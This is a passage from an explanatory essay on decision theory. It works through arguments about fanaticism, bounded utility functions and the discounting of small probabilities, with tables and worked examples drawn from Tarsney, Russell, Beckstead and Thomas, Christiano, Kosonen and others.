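Tarsney uses these gambles to build a money pump with three tickets. One depends on a green coin, and the other two depend on the same blue coin. The table shows their prizes, using the numbers from the previous table.

| First tails on toss | Probability | Green ticket | Smaller blue ticket | Larger blue ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 32 | 512 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 |
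| 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| … | … | … | … | … |

A fanatic must first choose one of the blue tickets. Anyone who takes the larger one may, after seeing the blue coin's tosses, give up the prize in exchange for the green ticket. The fanatic reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the larger blue ticket pays 16,384. The green ticket has a one-in-32 chance of paying 1,048,576, which is already better than 16,384 for certain, so the fanatic will make the exchange. The same is true of every other prize.
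2. The fanatic can foresee this. Choosing the larger blue ticket will therefore always mean ending up with the green one.
3. The smaller blue ticket pays more than the green one for each number of tosses, with the same probabilities. It dominates the green ticket, so the fanatic chooses it.
4. But the larger blue ticket pays more than the smaller one on every sequence of tosses. The fanatic is certain to get less than they would have by taking the larger ticket and keeping the prize.

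The pump works only if there is no largest prize. If all three tickets stopped after a fixed number of tosses, an expected-value maximizer would sometimes win enough on the blue coin to keep the prize. They would then choose the larger blue ticket, and the option to exchange it could only improve its expected value. Gambles without a largest prize need not be exotic, since ordinary uncertainty about how long a civilization will last was enough to produce an infinite expected value.

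A fanatic could try to escape by resolving in advance to keep whatever the larger blue ticket pays. Keeping a resolution makes sense when the temptation to break it comes from weakness of will, but here the person still prefers the green ticket after careful thought. Tarsney finds it hard to see why an earlier plan should override that preference.

Tarsney thinks fanatics would do better to accept that rational people can make dominated choices. With infinitely many possibilities, someone may be unable to coordinate present and future choices perfectly, which could be bad luck rather than irrationality. A commenter on the forum post *Why I'm a fanatic* similarly argues that occasional dominated choices may be no worse than giving up other attractive principles. This reply is reasonable if the arguments for fanaticism are strong, but it does not support those arguments. Tarsney considers the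 money pump a strong argument against fanaticism.

Even if the pump proves that fanatical preferences are irrational, that doesn't prove that people must turn down extreme long shots. Someone might have no preference between a sure gain and a tiny chance of an enormous one, without regarding them as equally good. To rule this out, opponents of fanaticism also need completeness, the principle that a rational person always either prefers one of two options or regards them as equally good.

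### Contradictions in infinite cases

The money pump puts fanaticism in conflict with principles of rational choice, but the principles behind the arguments for fanaticism also conflict with each other. Russell shows this for Separability, the principle that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better. Beckstead and Thomas rely on Separability in their argument about distant galaxies.

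Russell compares three gambles, W, X and Y, assuming that only the number of happy lives matters. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, then tosses a bonus coin once. The table shows the number of happy lives in each case.

| | Bonus heads, first heads on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Bonus tails, first heads on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
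| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

W has a ½ chance of 2 lives, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. X and Y each have the same chances of 1, 3, 7 and so on, so W stochastically dominates both. If one gamble takes place here and another in a distant galaxy, Separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and W there, which is better than X here and Y there. But X + Y and W + W produce the same total in every case, so W + W would have to be better than itself. Separability and stochastic dominance therefore can't both hold without exception if the number of lives is all that matters.

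*A St Petersburg Paradox for risky welfare aggregation* (Goodsell 2021) shows that Anteriority conflicts with other basic principles about value. Tarsney's version of the argument uses the premises of the argument for fanaticism, except that it doesn't need transitivity between gambles and adds the assumption that enough bad lives can make any outcome worse than any other. In the simplified example below, one bad life cancels out one good life.

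| | State 1 (probability 1/2) | State 2 (1/4) | State 3 (1/8) | State 4 (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 1 person | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Group B, 2 people | – | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Group C, 4 people | – | – | Good | Bad |
| Group D, 8 people | – | – | – | Good |
| Good lives minus bad lives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern continues forever, with each group twice as large as the one before. Every possible result of this first gamble is better than adding nobody. A second gamble swaps the good and bad lives, so each of its results is worse than adding nobody. Superdominance therefore implies that the first gamble is better.

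Each person nevertheless has the same chances in both gambles. The person in group A will certainly exist and has an even chance of a good or a bad life. Each person in group B has a ¼ chance of a good life, a ¼ chance of a bad one and a ½ chance of never existing. In every later group, the chances of a good life and a bad life are also equal, so by Anteriority the two gambles are equally good. If the table stopped at some last group, its members would have no later state in which their luck was reversed, so their chances would differ between the two gambles and the contradiction would disappear.

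### Giving up a principle

Fanatics can reply that these contradictions arise only with infinitely many possible results, while the Anteriority argument needs only finitely many. They could therefore restrict either Anteriority or Superdominance to finite cases. Russell finds that restricted versions of the principles, together with stronger assumptions elsewhere, still support fanaticism. But Russell is not persuaded by the original arguments, remains undecided about fanaticism, and thinks all the consistent views are very strange. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replies to Russell and Goodsell that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be justified and that the argument is still compelling.

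Tarsney objects that restricting a principle can undermine the reason for holding it. If Anteriority is true because only individuals matter, it should hold however many possible results there are. But some rules that are reliable in finite cases fail in infinite ones. For example, changing the order of addition can give the Pasadena game any expected value, although it never changes a finite sum. So the contradictions are a reason to doubt the general principles, but they do not show that the principles fail in the finite cases that the argument for fanaticism uses.

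Tarsney therefore also argues against Anteriority directly. To apply it, we must identify the same person in different possible worlds and compare their chances. Tarsney doubts that any fact about who is the same person across worlds could matter so much morally. In Tarsney's view, individuals still matter, but we should first judge how good each whole outcome is for the people in it and then compare the outcomes.

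Tarsney gives a finite example in which Anteriority seems wrong. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two spacecraft designs. Design 1 will work only if one theory of physics is true, and design 2 only if a rival theory is true. The theories are equally likely. If the first is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. If the second is true, there is probably no other intelligent life.

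Each individual has the same chances with either design, so Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. But Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer design 2, and even to pay somewhat more for it, because intelligent life will then almost certainly survive somewhere, while design 1 carries about a 50% chance that it will end everywhere.

Anyone who shares this preference also lets civilizations they cannot affect influence their choice, which weakens the Egyptology argument. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a modest influence of this kind might be acceptable. They object when distant events outweigh an enormous advantage in both the size and the probability of a benefit.

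Someone can prefer design 2 and still be a fanatic. The square-root agent would choose it because saving humanity adds more utility in an otherwise empty universe than in one full of other civilizations, yet this agent still accepts any long shot if the prize is large enough. So Tarsney's example casts doubt on an important premise of an argument for fanaticism, but someone who wants to refuse every extreme long shot still needs a separate reason.

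## Putting a ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function lets someone refuse every extreme long shot and still follow expected-utility theory. If utility always lies between a floor L and a ceiling M, so does every expected utility, even for a gamble with infinitely many prizes. A choice that makes a difference only with probability p can change expected utility by at most p × (M − L), however large the stake.

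One agent in earlier examples had the utility function

u(x) = x / (x + 10⁶),

where x is the number of lives saved. Its floor is 0 and its ceiling is 1. Saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of about 0.001, so no prize can make a 0.0005 chance preferable.

Pascal's mugger has little power over this agent. If five dollars could otherwise do a thousandth as much good as saving a life, they are worth 10⁻⁹ in utility. The agent therefore keeps the money whenever the mugger has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his promise, however much he offers. A St. Petersburg game that saves 2ⁿ lives is worth the same to the agent as saving about 19 lives for certain. An infinite prize can be given a utility of 1, and a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of it is then worth far less than saving one life.

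The function can also cover losses if we write it as x/(|x| + 10⁶) and count lives lost as negative. Utility then lies between −1 and 1. A Pasadena game with payoffs in lives now has the same expected utility whatever order we add its terms in. The game is worth about as much as saving 0.69 lives.

### Choices near the ceiling

The ceiling also affects choices without tiny probabilities. Someone sure of saving 10⁸ people has a utility of 0.9901. If they accept a 1% risk of saving nobody, their expected utility can't exceed 0.99, so they will refuse the risk however many people they could save by taking it.

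| Lives saved for certain | Utility | Smallest risk of saving nobody that no prize can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000999 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 million | 0.9901 | 0.99% |
| 8 billion | 0.999875 | 0.0125% |
| 1 trillion | 0.999999 | One in a million |

In the second row, the agent would rather save a million people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving everyone who will ever exist. Saving one person instead of nobody also matters more to this agent than raising the number saved from a trillion to any larger number.

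Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with two gambles on a fair coin. On heads, the first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives 10⁸⁰. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first gamble is better. This extreme risk aversion arises at even odds, so it can't be attributed to the strangeness of tiny probabilities.

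A floor causes the opposite problem. The agent would prefer a 99% chance of losing any number of lives larger than 10⁸ to a certain loss of 10⁸, because the gamble includes a 1% chance of losing nobody. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible. An agent with a ceiling but no floor would avoid this risk-seeking but would be a negative fanatic.

A ceiling on utility can even favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia with good records of a long and happy past. Its historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another, which a ceiling can favour, would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

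Suppose the recorded past contains as much good as a trillion lives, while in the hidden past described by the conspiracy theory, good and bad cancel out. If the recorded past is real, the first policy does as much good as saving a billion lives, but it adds only about 10⁻⁹ to utility because utility is already so close to its ceiling. If the conspiracy theory is true, the second policy does as much good as saving 1,000 lives and adds about 0.001 to utility. Given a one-in-100,000 chance that the theory is true, the second policy has ten times the expected utility of the first, although its expected value is only a hundredth of a life.

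### Where the ceiling should be

The ceiling of 1 is only a choice of unit, but the speed at which utility approaches it matters. With this function, utility reaches half the ceiling at a million lives, and replacing 10⁶ with another number moves that halfway point.

| Halfway point | Chance below which no prize beats a sure 1,000 lives | Sure number of lives at which the agent refuses a 1% risk for any prize | Philanthropist's choice |
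|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ lives | 1 in 1,000 | 99 million | Safe bet |
| 10¹⁰ lives | 1 in 10 million | 990 billion | Safe bet |
| 10²⁰ lives | 1 in 10¹⁷ | About 10²² | Long shot |

A higher halfway point makes the agent less timid about large numbers of lives but more willing to take long shots. The philanthropist switches to the one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ people when the halfway point passes about a trillion. No halfway point avoids both kinds of counterintuitive choice, as we would expect from the trilemma between fanaticism, timidity and intransitivity.

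One way to choose the halfway point is to ask people about their preferences. Someone's halfway point is a million lives if they would not give up saving a million for certain in exchange for an even chance of saving any larger number, but would give up saving any smaller number for an even chance of saving enough people. This fits the standard view that a utility function only represents an agent's preferences. But few people have a settled answer to this question, and it seems odd for the importance of other people's lives to depend on the chooser's taste for risk.

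Physics might provide a less arbitrary limit. A commenter on Paul Christiano's blog post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests multiplying the greatest possible density of information by the volume of space and time that we can still affect. This would make the number of possible outcomes finite, so one of them must be the best. But the limit would be too high to rule out many long shots. If the limit were 10⁸⁰ lives and utility rose in proportion to lives up to that point, a one-in-10⁷⁶ chance of the largest prize would still be better than saving 1,000 people for certain. The limit also depends on current physics, which a mugger can claim is wrong.

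It is also unclear which lives to count. About 10¹¹ people have already lived. If their lives were good and they count towards the total, an agent with a halfway point of a million starts with a utility of 0.99999, and nothing it does can add more than 0.00001. The distant past then affects its choices, as in Wilkinson's Egyptology argument. The agent could instead count only the lives at stake in each decision, but the value of its work would depend on how it divided up its decisions. A thousand rescues of 1,000 people each would have a total utility of 0.999 if it considered them separately and 0.5 if it considered them together.

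### Axioms that imply a ceiling

Some decision theorists think utility must have a ceiling at some level, because axioms of rational preference imply one. The statistician Leonard Savage derived expected-utility theory from seven axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Peter Fishburn later proved that these axioms allow only bounded utility functions.

A simplified version of the reasoning uses two St. Petersburg tickets that depend on the same coin tosses. They pay the same prizes, except that the second pays more if the first toss lands heads. Suppose utility has no ceiling and the prizes grow quickly enough for the first ticket to be better than any single prize. It is then better than every possible result of the second ticket, so by one of Savage's axioms it must be at least as good as the second ticket. But the second ticket never pays less and has a 50% chance of paying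 more, so by his other axioms it must be better. If utility has a ceiling, the contradiction can't arise, because no gamble is better than all of its own prizes.

Christiano derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. The argument uses three principles:

- Antisymmetry: two options can't each be better than the other.
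- Unbounded Utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that an even chance of the next outcome, with a fixed baseline otherwise, is always better than the present one for certain.
- Dominance: replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

For someone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved, the outcomes could be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with a baseline of 0. The table shows a gamble with these prizes and a better replacement for each.

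| Lives saved | Probability | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | Even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

By Dominance, making all the replacements produces a better gamble. But the new gamble has the same probabilities as the old one, with a ½ chance of saving nobody, a ¼ chance of saving 1, a ⅛ chance of saving 3 and so on. The gamble is therefore better than itself, which Antisymmetry forbids. The agent with the bounded function avoids this contradiction because it eventually refuses a replacement, preferring to save 531,441 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 1,594,323.

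If there is no limit in either direction, a weaker form of Dominance is enough for a contradiction. This version says only that a gamble is better than a sure outcome if every part of it is, and worse if every part is worse. Consider a gamble with a ½ chance of saving 1 life, a ¼ chance of losing 3, a ⅛ chance of saving 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27 and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

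0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, …

If we pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than doing nothing. If we instead leave the first result alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is better than doing nothing. The whole gamble must therefore be both better and worse than doing nothing.

Christiano considers giving up Unbounded Utilities the easiest solution, but points out that this principle only describes someone's preferences, so it isn't clear that anyone can reject it. For people who have such preferences, Christiano suggests that the most appealing option may be to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. In a later addition to the post, Christiano is more sympathetic to giving up Dominance, but still finds that jarring.

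### Changing the axioms instead

People who think value has no limit can treat these proofs as evidence against the axioms. A comment quoted beneath Christiano's post reads, "The utility function is not up for grabs." On this view, principles of rationality should help people pursue what they care about and should not require them to care less about the billionth life than the first.

Several alternative sets of axioms allow unbounded utility by limiting the gambles to which they apply. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives conditions under which every gamble in a given set has a finite expected utility, even if utility is unbounded and some gambles have infinitely many prizes. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* modifies Savage's theory by dropping the requirement that an agent be able to rank every pair of options. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations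 of Statistics," and Other Models* adds a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, if one gamble is better than another, it must still be better when its prizes are capped at a high enough level. The theory can then handle any distribution with a finite mean, including normal distributions.

The blog post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms that admit the St. Petersburg game only as a "second-class citizen", much as mathematicians admit functions whose integrals are infinite. The axioms exclude games that mix infinite gains and losses. The post concludes that Savage's axioms give no reason to think that utility must be bounded.

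This is a good answer to the claim that unbounded utility is incoherent, but only if people never face the excluded gambles. Some commenters on Christiano's post suggest that a rational agent might combine finitely many gambles into a new one, but not infinitely many. Christiano replies that our uncertainty about the number of happy people already seems to resemble a St. Petersburg game. If so, the new axioms would give no guidance in ordinary decisions. De Blanc's theorem raises the same worry about anyone who takes every computable hypothesis seriously.

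Limiting each decision to finitely many outcomes doesn't clearly help either. Christiano imagines a person who might face infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many possible outcomes. How the person's parents raise them affects what they would do in each of those decisions, so the parents' own choices have infinitely many possible outcomes.

Even if the arguments for boundedness succeed, they don't determine where the ceiling should be. Savage's axioms allow a utility function that reaches half its maximum at 3^^^^3 lives, just as they allow one that does so at a million. An agent with the first function would still accept almost every long shot anyone has proposed, including many of the mugger's offers.

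### Small changes to a small risk

Even with a low ceiling, tiny changes in probability can still decide what the agent does. Tarsney points out that a ceiling limits the appeal of a long shot but can also make the safe bet worth very little. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-million risk of losing a future that would otherwise contain 10¹⁶ good lives and, for simplicity, that no other lives count. The agent whose halfway point is a million can either save 1,000 people for certain or reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸.

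If humanity keeps its future, utility is already within 10⁻¹⁰ of the ceiling, and saving 1,000 more people adds only about 10⁻²³. If it loses that future, saving them adds about 0.001, but the chance of this is one in a million. The rescue therefore adds about

10⁻⁶ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹

to expected utility. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ moves that much probability from a utility of 0 to a utility of almost 1, so it adds about 10⁻⁸. The agent lets the 1,000 people die for the sake of a one-in-100-million change in probability.

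| Risk of losing the future | Expected utility of saving 1,000 people | Smallest reduction in risk the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a billion |
| One in a trillion | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The safer the future already is, the smaller the reduction the bounded agent needs to outweigh the 1,000 lives. An expected-value maximizer would require a reduction of more than one in 10¹³ in every row, because 10⁻¹³ × 10¹⁶ = 1,000. The bounded agent requires a larger reduction than that in the first three rows but a smaller one in the last, where it would give up the 1,000 lives for a reduction of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which saves only 20 lives in expectation.

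The agent could limit the influence of small changes in probability by having a utility ceiling that some outcomes reach. If every outcome with at least a billion good lives had the maximum utility of 1, adding a billion good lives to every possible outcome would be at least as good as any change in probability. But the agent would be indifferent between a future with a billion good lives and one with ten billion. Tarsney finds this implausible, and proves that if every outcome can be improved on, anyone who always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough change in probability must either have circular preferences or sometimes fail to prefer a better outcome to a worse one.

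## Ignoring small probabilities

Small-probability discounting treats probabilities below some threshold as zero but leaves the prize at its full value, whereas a ceiling on utility limits how much an enormous prize can count. Under discounting, the mugger's promise counts for nothing, however much he promises, because the chance that he will keep it is far below any proposed threshold.

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small probabilities as a solution to the St. Petersburg game. In a 1714 letter quoted by Beckstead and Thomas, he wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, which most people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. With Buffon's threshold, the game is worth $13, because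 the chance of needing exactly 13 tosses is 1 in 8,192 and the chance of needing 14 is 1 in 16,384. With Condorcet's, it is worth $17.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea of ignoring small probabilities in 2014. Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton thinks the threshold below which a probability can be ignored is subjective, within reason.

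Regulators similarly ignore what they call *de minimis* risks. US Food and Drug Administration rules, for example, allow residues of a cancer-causing animal drug in food if the lifetime risk of cancer from eating them is no more than one in a million. Tarsney notes that writers on de minimis risk tend to treat the idea as a rule of thumb for policymakers, not as a basic principle of rationality. A rule of thumb can have exceptions when the stakes are very high, but discounting must apply without exception to protect people from the mugger.

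Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a case in which ignoring tiny probabilities seems the wiser policy. Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin. Heads will create a vast number of happy planets, while tails will bring everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, after which Satan will repeat the offer. Satan can make the offer about 20 million times before the Sun makes life on Earth impossible, and the chance of getting even one heads in that many tosses is one in a googolplex. If Satan promises enough planets, Pascal maximizes expected value by accepting every time, but this almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. Appeals to the long run are usually made in support of maximizing expected value, but here they count against it, because refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy.

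### Four versions of the rule

Suppose the threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. A donor can either save 10 people for certain or take a 0.005% chance of saving a million, which saves 50 people in expectation. There are at least four ways to apply the threshold:

- State discounting ignores improbable states of the world.
- Outcome discounting ignores improbable outcomes.
- Tail discounting ignores the best 0.01% and the worst 0.01% of each option's possible results, except to break ties.
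- Quantile discounting lines up each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options at every point, median with median and so on. An option loses if it is ahead over no more than 0.01% of the line and behind over nearly all the rest.

Under all four approaches, the donor rejects the long shot. Under three of them, the donor ignores, respectively, the state in which it succeeds, the outcome in which a million people live, and the top 0.01% of its results, which includes its whole chance of success. Under quantile discounting, the donor rejects the long shot because it does better than the alternative over only 0.005% of the line.

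The versions give different answers if the million people already have a 50% chance of being saved. The long shot then raises that chance to 50.005%, while the safe bet saves 10 more people whatever happens to the million.

| Rule | Chance rises from 0 to 0.005% | Chance rises from 50% to 50.005% | Reason for the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Long shot | Long shot | It saves 40 more people in expectation |
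| State discounting | Safe bet | Safe bet | The state in which the long shot makes the difference has a probability of 0.005% |
| Outcome discounting | Safe bet | Long shot | Every outcome has a probability of about 50% |
| Tail discounting | Safe bet | Long shot | Without the tails, the averages are 500,050 and 500,010 lives |
| Quantile discounting | Safe bet | Safe bet | The long shot is ahead over only 0.005% of the line |

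Tarsney concludes that tail discounting can be just as fanatical as expected-value maximization when a choice slightly changes a moderate probability, as votes and efforts to prevent extinction usually do. State discounting avoids this in the donor example only because that example has a separate state in which the donor's choice makes the difference. Tarsney's two-column example has no such state.

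### Splitting one outcome into many

Anyone who ignores improbable states or outcomes must decide what counts as a single state or outcome. Beckstead and Thomas imagine the devil offering someone a one-half chance of ten years of happy life. Counted as one outcome, the ten years have a probability far above the threshold for ignoring outcomes. But they could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below that threshold. Someone who lists these separately will ignore them all and see no reason to accept the offer.

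Sometimes every possibility is below the threshold. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, so a person who ignored improbable states could not evaluate a bet on the order of the cards.

Tarsney describes two repairs but thinks both remain too sensitive to small differences. One is to ignore only outcomes much less probable than the most probable one, say by a factor of 10,000. Suppose two rescue plans each have a 50% chance of saving nobody. If plan A succeeds, it saves 1,000 people. If plan B succeeds, it saves some number from 1,001 to 11,000, all equally likely. Each of these 10,000 numbers has a probability of 0.005%, so it is 10,000 times less likely than saving nobody. Someone who uses this repair therefore ignores every way plan B could succeed and chooses plan A, although plan B is just as likely to succeed and would save more people if it did.

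The other repair is to ignore the least probable outcomes until their total probability reaches the threshold. This works well for the rescue plans, since it ignores only two of plan B's 10,000 successes, but less well for the donor's original long shot. If saving nobody counts as one outcome, success is the least probable outcome and the donor ignores it. But if the donor distinguishes nearly 100,000 slightly different ways of failing, each with a probability of 0.001%, the donor ignores ten of those failures and counts the success. Describing failure in more detail therefore makes the long shot the better choice.

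Tail discounting avoids this problem because it depends on how good the results are, not on how finely someone lists them. But it is very sensitive to the exact threshold. If the threshold is 0.01%, tail discounting ranks a 0.0101% chance of saving one person above a 0.0099% chance of saving everyone on Earth. Beckstead and Thomas consider its timidity especially extreme and implausible.

### Dominated choices

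The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities conflicts with dominance. If a free ticket gives a 0.005% chance of saving a million people and has no drawbacks, taking it is better than leaving it. But someone who treats that chance as zero has no reason to take it.

Monton replies that people should use dominance to break ties, and so accept the free ticket. This doesn't help with the rescue plans, because ignoring plan B's successes produces a clear preference for plan A, not a tie. One could check for dominance before ignoring anything, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that similar problems arise when one option almost dominates another. If one of plan B's 10,000 possible numbers were 999 instead of 1,001, plan B would no longer dominate plan A, and the donor would choose plan A again. Tail discounting is consistent with stochastic dominance, provided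 people use the ignored tails to break ties.

Even tail discounting conflicts with Independence, an axiom of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y, a given chance of X is better than the same chance of Y if the rest of the gamble is the same. Kosonen considers money pumps based on this conflict a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

For example, suppose a donor will receive a grant if a fair coin lands heads. The donor could then use it to save 10 people for certain or to take a 0.015% chance of saving a million. Before the toss, the donor can sign a contract that commits the grant to the certain rescue, but the legal fees will reduce the number saved to 9.

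1. After heads, the long shot's 0.015% chance is above the threshold, so the donor would choose it over saving 10 people.
2. Before the toss, the donor foresees this. Leaving the contract unsigned therefore means an overall chance of 0.0075% of saving a million people, which the donor ignores.
3. The donor signs, which gives a 50% chance of saving 9 people.
4. Leaving the contract unsigned and then choosing the certain rescue would have given a 50% chance of saving 10.

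The donor could avoid the loss by resolving, before the toss, to choose the certain rescue, but this resolution has the same weakness as the fanatic's resolution to keep the blue ticket's prize.

### Weighting probabilities instead of ignoring them

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory can reduce the influence of small probabilities without setting any of them to zero. Each agent has a risk function r that turns a probability p into a weight r(p). A gamble that pays V with probability p and nothing otherwise then has a value of

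r(p) × u(V),

where u(V) is the utility of the prize. A cautious agent might square each probability, so that a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of 10⁻¹². If utility is proportional to the number of lives saved, that chance is better than saving 1,000 people for certain only if the prize is more than 10¹⁵ lives, instead of 10⁹. The philanthropist's one-in-a-billion chance has a weight of 10⁻¹⁸ and needs a prize of more than 10²¹ lives, the same number that the square-root agent required.

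Beckstead and Thomas point out that risk weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism unless utility has a ceiling, because without one, some prize is always large enough to justify the gamble. Squaring probabilities also makes almost no difference to the donor who can raise a probability from 50% to 50.005%. The weight rises from 25% to just over 25.005%, which is almost exactly the same increase.

Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting is an extreme form of risk weighting. The weight is infinitesimally close to zero for probabilities below the threshold and infinitesimally close to 1 for probabilities near enough to certainty, and it rises steadily in between. These infinitesimal differences matter only in a tie. Buchak's own theory requires the weight to be a real number that rises with the probability, so a large enough stake can make up for any probability above zero, however small.

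### Negligible risks that add up

Someone who faced Buffon's 1-in-10,000 risk of death every day would have a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. In 2020, Lundgren and Stefánsson objected that a person who follows a de minimis rule can make a catastrophe almost inevitable by repeatedly ignoring small risks of one.

The same problem arises when many people each have a small chance of helping. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If there are 100,000 interceptors and each has an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, launching them all gives a 99.3% chance of success. But people who consider the launches one at a time and ignore each tiny chance will launch none.

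A natural reply is to apply the threshold to a whole series of choices. People would then need to decide which choices to group together, a problem much like deciding what counts as a single outcome. For example, the risk from driving might fall below the threshold over a day but not over a lifetime, and the threshold doesn't determine which period to use.

### Discounting and the far future

Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat every argument for giving priority to the far future, though it may seem to. The forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* sets out the reasoning.

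Kosonen argues that human extinction is probable enough to worry about, since estimates of the risk this century are above any reasonable threshold. Whether extinction from a particular cause is above the threshold depends on how precisely one describes the cause. Extinction from a pandemic this century may be above it, while extinction from an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is certainly below it. Tail discounting also does not ignore extinction if there is a significant chance of a worse future, perhaps because suffering outweighs happiness, and a significant chance of a better one, because extinction then lies in the middle of the range of outcomes rather than in the tails.

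Another argument is that the future looks too small to matter once people ignore improbable possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen thinks it is overconfident to treat these possibilities as negligible, but also shows how much is at stake when only ordinary human lives are counted. The table compares three uses of $10,000 with giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save about 2.5 lives. Its figures are based on a steady population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years.

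| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the chance of extinction this century | Future lives needed to match 2.5 lives saved | A future long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 87,000 years (12 trillion lives) |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 1 million years (140 trillion lives) |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 82,500 trillion | 1 billion years (140,000 trillion lives) |

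The reductions in the second column are far below every threshold anyone has suggested, so a donor who ignores small differences in probability would still give the $10,000 to the malaria charity. Kosonen answers that donors resemble the people with the interceptors and should plausibly consider what they can achieve together. Spending $1 billion on AI safety might reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, assuming that the risk from AI is 0.1% this century and that the money removes a hundredth of it. That reduction is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. With the median expert estimate of 5%, the reduction would be 1 in 2,000, which is above both.

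A commenter on the post doubts that utilitarians can use this reply. Utilitarians judge an act by comparing the results of the available options, and one donor can't choose what the others do. Rule utilitarians could accept the reply, since they ask which rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. But the commenter sees no reason to care what would happen if everyone followed a rule when not everyone will. Kosonen's argument is therefore more convincing against people who ignore improbable outcomes, or the tails of the distribution, than against those who ignore any small difference their own choice makes.

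### A cycle of improvements

Pietro Cibinel argued in 2023 that Nicolausian discounting, the practice of ignoring small probabilities, can avoid fanaticism only by making preferences circular. People who ignore small probabilities but not small differences in probability will still accept long shots that slightly raise a middling probability. If they ignore small differences too, their preferences become circular.

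Tarsney's theorem, from the discussion of bounded utility, applies to anyone who always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough change in probability. The table shows a small version of the proof, with four equally likely states and an agent who ignores differences in probability of up to one in four. Each step adds one unit of value to every state and then removes four units from one of them.

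| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At every step, three states gain one unit and the other loses three. The agent ignores the loss because its probability is only one in four, so it prefers each result to the one before. Yet after four steps, every state is back to its original value. An expected-value maximizer would be indifferent at every step, because the average is always 4.

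With n equally likely states, each step adds one unit in every state and removes n units from a different state, so the agent is back at the start after n steps. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 gives a cycle of 10,000 steps, each with a 99.99% chance of gaining one unit and a 0.01% chance of losing 9,999. An agent that paid a cent per step would end the cycle $100 poorer. Insisting on a bigger sure improvement, such as 1,000 lives, does not prevent the cycle, because the unit can be as large as the agent likes. In Tarsney's original version, each step removes n + 1 units, so the agent ends up with one unit less in every state than it started with.

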